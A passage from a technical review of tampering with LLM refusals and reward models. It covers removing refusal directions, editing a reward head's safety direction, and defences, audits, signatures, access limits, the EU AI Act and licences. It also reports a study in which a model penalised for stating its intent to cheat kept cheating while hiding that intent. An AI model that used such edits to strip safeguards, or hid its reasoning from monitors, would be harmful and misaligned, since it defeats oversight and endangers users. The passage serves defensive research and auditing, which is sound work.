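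They conclude that no method produced refusals that were spread widely through the network, separate from general ability and easy to correct. At least two of these goals probably conflict. If refusal depends on many parts of a network, an attacker will struggle to remove it, but a developer will also struggle to correct it when the model refuses harmless requests.

### Refusals that come back

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ask what happens when someone removes refusal from a model and another person later fine-tunes it for ordinary purposes. They edited the refusal direction in the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained copies in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or with RLHF, and measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts:

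| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning reversed 69% of the edit's effect on average, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained refusals. Those few examples showed the model directly how to refuse. The same training raised the refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so most of the change in the edited models was recovery from the edit.

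The RLHF run left the edit's effect almost intact. It used an unaltered Skywork reward model that scores harmful answers low, so the training pushed towards refusal. But RLHF can only reinforce answers the policy writes, and the edited models rarely refused. The two runs also used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to the training methods.

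Even where refusals returned, the edit stayed in the weights. To measure how much of it training had undone, the researchers compared the size of the weights' component along the steering direction $v$ at three points:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert v^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert v^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert v^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert v^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

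A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the component has regained its original size. The mean was 0.004 and no run exceeded 0.02. The models must have recovered in some other way, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify. They suspect that the recovered refusals no longer depend on the original direction, but they didn't test this by repeating the edit. If they are right, ordinary training produced by accident what ReFAT is designed to produce.

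This recovery is too uneven to count as a safeguard. Llama-3-8B recovered less than half of its lost refusals, while SOLAR recovered all of them, and both results depended on someone else's training data happening to include refusals. The recovery also means that checking whether the weights contain an edit is a poor way to tell how the model behaves.

### Training a defended model on an altered reward

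INSEP, ReFAT and longer refusals all protect the policy against edits or hostile prompts. They may not protect it against training on an altered reward, which can change any of the policy's weights.

Nobody seems to have tested these three defences against an altered reward. Brugere and colleagues cover nine defences, including their own, and list the attacks that each one's developers ran. None of the attacks involves reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues did run RLHF, but they used an ordinary reward model on policies without a defence.

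In theory, INSEP should not change where the training ends up. The exponential tilt depends on the starting policy only through its answer probabilities, which INSEP is designed to preserve while changing the hidden states behind them. If it preserves them exactly, the defended and undefended policies have the same optimum under any reward, altered or not. The defence could still make that optimum harder to reach, but its result under harmful fine-tuning gives little reason to expect this.

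Longer refusals might help more, because they reduce how often the model complies before any tampering. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-3B failed to refuse about 7% of harmful questions. At that rate, 44% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one compliant answer. After the extra training, it refused all 550 questions, which suggests a true compliance rate below about 0.5%. At 0.5%, only 4% of groups would contain a compliant answer for an altered reward to reinforce. That would slow training on the altered reward at first, but each compliant answer that earned a high reward would make the next one more likely.

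In *Token Buncher*, Feng and colleagues also proposed a defence against reinforcement learning on a harmful reward. They train the policy to vary its answers less. If all the answers to a prompt are nearly the same, they earn nearly the same reward, and the optimiser has little to learn from. They tested this defence against a reward that openly favours harm, but not against scores from a reward model with an edited safety direction.

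INSEP assumes an attacker who edits a model after its release. But if a supplier alters a reward model that other developers use, the developers' own training would do the damage before release. Applying INSEP afterwards wouldn't repair it, because INSEP preserves a model's existing refusals and deliberately adds none. Fine-tuning on longer refusals or shaping a trustworthy reward to favour refusal could restore some refusals, but the developers would first have to notice the loss.

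### Protecting the reward model itself

None of the defences described here protects a reward model, and INSEP's approach wouldn't carry over to a linear reward head. Let $m$ be the average hidden state of safe answers minus that of harmful ones, measured just before the head. The average difference in their scores is

$$\bar r_{\text{safe}} - \bar r_{\text{harmful}} = w \cdot m.$$

To hide the contrast, a reward model with a linear head would have to make $m$ close to zero, and it would then no longer prefer safe answers on average. A policy can hide the contrast at the end of the prompt because it can still express a refusal later in its answer, whereas a linear head computes the score from a single hidden state. A two-layer head, like the one in *OR Else*, is less constrained because its score isn't a fixed weighted sum of the hidden state.

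A developer could instead try to ensure that the edit also damages the model's other abilities. Longer refusals seem to have this effect in a policy. Suppose a reward model represents quality along $(1, 0)$ and safety along $(0.8, 0.6)$, and its head is $w = (0.5, 1)$. Each unit of quality earns 0.5 points and each unit of safety earns 1. Deleting the safety direction from the head leaves the weights $(-0.3,\ 0.4)$. Safety then earns nothing, but each unit of quality loses 0.3 points, so the edited model ranks good answers below bad ones, and anyone who tests it will notice.

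An overlap between the safety and quality directions would stop only a crude edit. As long as the two directions differ at all, some other set of weights would reward quality but not safety. The overlap would also hinder legitimate corrections, such as making a reward model less cautious about harmless requests. Fein and colleagues were hindered by an overlap in the same way when they tried to remove sycophancy.

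## Can tampering be detected or prevented through audits, access limits and rules?

Developers can't stop a stranger from editing a reward model on a private computer, but they can test a reward model before training with it, check where the file came from and restrict what their own services allow. Laws and licences can also impose duties on whoever makes the edit. Several of these measures are already used for other purposes, but nobody seems to have tried any of them on a reward model with an edited safety direction.

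### Comparing scores before and after an edit

The most direct audit gives the original and the edited reward model the same safety prompts and compares their scores. RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, has a part suited to this. It contains 450 safety prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones. A reward model gets credit only if the good answer scores highest, so guessing would earn 25%. The overall score is the plain average of six parts, and an average like that can hide a narrow change. Here are invented results for an edit that damages only safety:

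| Part of the benchmark | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 40% | 41% |
| Maths | 65% | 66% |
| Safety | 90% | 78% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 85% | 87% |
| Ties (treating equally good answers alike) | 70% | 72% |
| Average | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The model now gets 22% of safety prompts wrong, up from 10%, but its average score has dropped by only 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues saw an average drop of the same size after combining their corrections, so a drop this small can't by itself rule out a serious loss of safety. If scores on the other five parts didn't change, a 20-point loss of safety, like the one in SAFER's corrupted models, would lower the average by 3.3 points, which is within the five-point margin that Fein and colleagues treated as acceptable.

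A single safety score can likewise hide a loss in one area, such as fraud. RewardBench 2 also pools prompts that a model should refuse with prompts that it should answer. RM-Bench separates the two because a reward model can improve on one while getting worse on the other, as the Llama-based model of Hong and colleagues did. A pooled score wouldn't change if the gain and the loss were equal.

Using the same prompts for both models makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an auditor tests both models on the same 450 safety prompts, and the edited model gets 20 wrong that the original got right and 5 right that the original got wrong. If the auditor had used a separate set of 450 prompts for each model, chance could plausibly explain the resulting 3.3-point drop in accuracy. With shared prompts, the auditor can look at just the 25 changed verdicts, and chance would produce a split at least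 as uneven as 20 to 5 only about once in 250 tries.

An edit can also shrink the gaps between scores without changing the rankings. Suppose safe answers scored 4 points above harmful ones before the edit and score 1 point above them now. Accuracy is still 100%, but under the exponential tilt with $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that complied with half of all harmful requests before training would comply with 12% of them afterward instead of 0.03%. An audit should therefore report the size of the safety gap and compare it with the gap on ordinary pairs, to check whether the edit shrank every gap equally.

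Researchers already run checks of this kind on their own edits. *BiasReducer* and *SteerRM* both report separate safety figures. SAFER comes closest to testing whether a benchmark would catch deliberate damage, and the first RewardBench did show the damage clearly. But the damage was large, and nobody had tried to hide it. Anyone can download a public benchmark and check an edit against it before releasing the model, so auditors should keep some of their prompts private. The scores of 1,800 answers to 450 prompts are also too few to determine the 4,096 weights in a reward head, so passing the test doesn't show that the head is unchanged.

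An audit of a reward model that takes its standard from examples holds only for the examples the auditor used. The model that Hong and colleagues built ranked an average of 85.6% of RM-Bench's safety pairs correctly when given one example pair (standard deviation 15.4 points across four runs) and 95.4% when given 64 (standard deviation 0.5 points). The experiment with reversed preferences changed only the examples, not the weights, so an auditor has to inspect the examples too.

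### Finding out which concepts lost weight

An auditor can't tell from a drop in the safety score alone what caused it, but comparing the reward heads from before and after the edit can help if the auditor has both. The weight that a linear head $w$ puts on a property with direction $c$ is $w \cdot c$, so the auditor can compute this for a list of properties in each head.

Suppose the original head is $w = (1,\ 0.5,\ 1)$, and a developer wants to remove a preference for length. The developer's contrast texts were careless, and the direction they produced is $p = (0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$. Full removal leaves the head $(1,\ -0.3,\ 0.4)$:

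| Property | Direction | Weight in the original | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Length | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Safety | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 0.14 |

The edit was meant to remove length, but it also removed 87% of the weight on safety. The auditor can recover the direction the developer used by subtracting the edited head from the original, which gives $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$, here $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$. "Length" was the wrong name for this direction, because its cosine with safety is 0.96 and its cosine with length is only 0.8.

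With a linear head, scoring the right texts would reveal anything this inspection can detect, but the inspection gives the auditor a list of suspect concepts. Its reliability depends on the concept directions, which can vary a good deal with the language model that wrote the texts used to compute them. An edit to an earlier layer leaves the head unchanged, so the auditor would have to rerun the network to detect it.

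The methods needed to audit for tampering exist, but using them for this purpose is still only an idea. Eldagla and colleagues measured how concept directions line up with a reward direction, and the concept tests of Bhalla and colleagues do something similar for preference data.

### Testing the policy

An audit of the trained policy can catch a loss of safety whatever caused it, but it needs many prompts. Suppose training on an altered reward has raised the policy's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 7%. On 100 prompts, the auditor would expect one harmful answer before and seven after, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifteen. On 500 prompts, the counts would be about 5 and 35, a gap that chance would be very unlikely to produce. Even if a policy refuses 300 out of 300 harmful requests, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as 1%.

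The developer can test whether the reward model was responsible by counting harmful answers in paired training runs, like those *BiasReducer* used for wordiness and sycophancy. Developers and researchers routinely test whether finished policies comply with harmful requests, but nobody seems to have run the paired comparison for a safety edit. Providers who let customers supply the reward face a related problem. They could audit that reward by slipping known harmful answers into the scoring, as has been proposed.

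### Checksums, signatures and records of edits

All of these audits need a trusted original or a good set of prompts. Integrity checks test only whether a file is the one it is supposed to be.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files match. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, displays SHA-256 checksums for large files. But an attacker who takes over the supplier's account can replace the file, and the site will then display the new file's checksum. A digital signature is made with a secret key, so someone who controls only the download page can't forge it, and anyone can verify that the holder of the key signed that exact file. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for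 signing models in April 2025.

A record of edits would list the original file, the direction, the contrast texts, the strength of the edit and the results of safety tests.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the one from which the checksum came | That the checksum is genuine, or that the first file was sound | In use |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved this exact file | That the signer is honest or tested the model | In use for some models |
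| Record of edits | The stated edit turns the original into this file, if someone repeats it | That the direction has the right name | Proposed |

Simple edits are unusually easy to verify from a record. Retraining is much harder to repeat exactly, but projection involves no training, so anyone with the original head, the direction and the strength can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the original head is $(1,\ 0.8)$ and the developer recorded removing half of its component along $(0,\ 1)$, the new head must be $(1,\ 0.4)$. If the file contains $(0.7,\ 0.4)$ instead, the first number was also changed without being declared.

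The same holds for some edits to the policy. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering direction into permanent changes to individual attention heads and neurons. Each affected block of weights $W$ changes by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u\, k^{\top},$$

where $u$ is the steering direction scaled to length one, $k$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. There is a formula for each of the three, so the method needs no fine-tuning. The researchers used it to make two seven-billion-parameter models refuse more often under jailbreak attacks. At equal performance on other tasks, it did 17.2% better on safety than the best method that steers a model while it runs.

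The edited model has the same structure as the original and runs in the same way, so its operation doesn't reveal the edit. But an auditor who has the original can subtract its weights from the edited model's. In each affected block, the difference points along $u$, which identifies what the edit targeted. Sun and colleagues found that their safety edits were concentrated in a few attention heads, so the auditor would know where to look first.

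Developers can also log changes that leave a model's weights untouched. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) steers a policy while it generates text. The method uses preference pairs to link features active in a prompt to features that are more common in rejected answers, then weakens those rejected-answer features at each token where they are active. It raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 4.39 to 5.02. A developer can record every feature the method changes and where it changes them.

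Of the 50 features the method most tends to weaken, 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. However, the second-ranked feature responded to questions or statements about illegal or clearly harmful activities. The aim was to improve ordinary conversation, and without a record of the changes, the weakening of a safety-related feature could easily have been missed.

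The log is not enough to determine whether the change matters. Weakening that feature might make the model less likely to write harmful material, or worse at recognising a harmful request. Wedgwood and colleagues ran no safety benchmarks. GPT-5-mini wrote the feature labels, and people did not check them systematically.

### Limits on access

Researchers who developed three of these methods recommend safeguards against misuse, but none has tested them. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to examples that steer a reward model towards harm, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters or refusal rules on regardless of what preference the reward model has learned. Restricting access looks weak, because in their own experiment ordinary safety data with the labels swapped was enough to steer the model towards harm. Filters that stay on are more promising for a company's own service,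 but they don't affect a policy that someone trains on the reward model's scores and runs elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues call weight editing dual-use because it could also remove safeguards, and they warn that people may share edited models without saying where they came from. They recommend testing edited models for both safety and ability, documenting the edits' intended uses and limits, and possibly controlling access to edits that substantially change safety behaviour. Wedgwood and colleagues advise using DSPA only alongside established safety measures and checking its effects on the kind of prompts it will be used with. Both teams have published their code, so they depend on others to follow this advice.

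In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let customers read and adjust SAE features in two open-weight Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Goodfire said it had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered what customers typed and what the models wrote. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. The company didn't publish a test of how well the filtering worked.

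Removing harmful features stops customers from turning them up, but not from turning down good ones, which is the edit that matters most here. One of Ember's advertised uses was to detect a jailbreak and turn up the model's refusal feature, so customers evidently had access to that feature. A control that can turn refusal up can usually also turn it down. If Ember's could, only the filters on inputs and outputs would have guarded against that edit.

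A hosted filter also works only on people who use the host. The Llama weights were already public, and Goodfire released Ember's SAEs in January 2025, so people could then run both on their own machines. Goodfire has since deprecated its SAE interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The company is moving this work into Silico, according to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party profile. Ember shows that a company can put feature filtering into practice, but it provides no evidence about whether the filtering prevented anything.

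### Does training on a safety signal spoil it for monitoring?

Developers can use the same internal signal to train a model and to monitor it, but some AI safety researchers strongly object to this. If a detector finds deceptive thoughts and training penalises whatever sets it off, the model can stop being deceptive, or it can represent the deception in a form that the detector misses. Both reduce the penalty, so the developer can no longer rely on the detector to tell which one happened.

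An experiment reported in 2025 by OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues supports this worry. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about the intention. That experiment dealt with written reasoning, but training can have a similar effect on hidden states. The INSEP defence hides a harmfulness direction for protective reasons, but doing so would also stop a monitor built on that direction from working.

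Thomas McGrath replies in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), where he proposes using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each piece of training data. He agrees that crude versions fail. For example, if the data teaches a model to do maths and talk like a pirate, deleting the direction for pirate talk from each training update doesn't work for long, because the model learns another way to represent it.

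McGrath argues that better designs avoid this. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a detector reads the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, and its output is used to reward the policy being trained. The policy can't change the frozen copy's weights, so it can influence the detector only through the text it writes. Goodfire says that this kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the detector could still detect hallucinations from the trained policy's own hidden states. The result is encouraging, but the claim is Goodfire's own and covers only one behaviour.

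McGrath also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, because they run constantly. A test before release happens once, so the developer can use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate the model. Critics could object that training against the first set may push the problem where neither set detects it. McGrath partly concedes this, because the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things, and he calls all the solutions "currently hypothetical".

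The dispute applies to edited reward models too, because a reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, like Goodfire's frozen copy. If a developer strengthens the reward model's harmlessness direction, trains a policy on the new scores, and then uses the same reward model to check whether the policy is safer, the scores will probably rise whether the policy has become safer or has only learned to write text that activates the direction. A sound check would use a reward model trained on different data, or people who read the answers. When Bhalla and colleagues trained on a score for refusal, they sensibly judged the result by how often the model actually refused.

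### When does a modifier take on legal duties in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is the computing power used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original model.

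A latent edit takes far less compute than the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for training, and the threshold is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. To compute a difference-of-means direction, a developer might run 600 texts of 500 tokens each through a reward model of the same size. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold, and applying the edit adds almost nothing to the total.

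Training a policy on the edited scores takes more computation, but still too little to reach the threshold. A run of 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt (the batch size Hong and colleagues used), would need about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly one ten-thousandth of the threshold. This estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per answer and 12 operations per parameter per token to generate the answers, score them and train the policy.

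Computing power is a reasonable stand-in for new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor one for lost safeguards, which someone can remove with little computation. The threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle decide that a small edit had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it is unlikely to do so for an edited reward model. The guidelines look at whether a model can generate text, speech, images or video, so a reward model, which returns a number, may not even count as a general-purpose model.

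Other parts of the Act fit the problem better. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as certain medical products, becomes its provider, regardless of how much computing power the change used. A change is substantial if it was unplanned and affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so a small edit could qualify. Article 15 will also require measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate "pre-trained components used in training", which describes a tampered reward model well. This duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, who would need audits and integrity checks to meet it.

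### What do open-weight licences forbid?

Licences for open models vary. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures. Google's policy for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 prohibits attempts to get around safety filters. It also prohibits deliberately making the model, or a model derived from it, break the policy's other rules. These terms also apply to a reward model built on one of these models, although neither policy mentions reward models. Someone who removes a reward model's preference for safety to train an unsafe chatbot would probably breach the terms. A company that weakens the preference by accident would have a good defence, since both clauses concern deliberate acts.

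The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen3 and Olmo, does not restrict what people use a model for. Anyone may change the weights and pass them on if they keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. The licence would therefore allow a supplier to remove the safety preference from a reward model built on Qwen3 and publish the result. The supplier would have to state that the files had changed, but not what the change did.

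Stricter licence terms are hard to enforce against a private edit, because the developer who issued the licence never sees the edit. They are easier to enforce against companies and public suppliers, which can be identified and have customers and other interests to protect.
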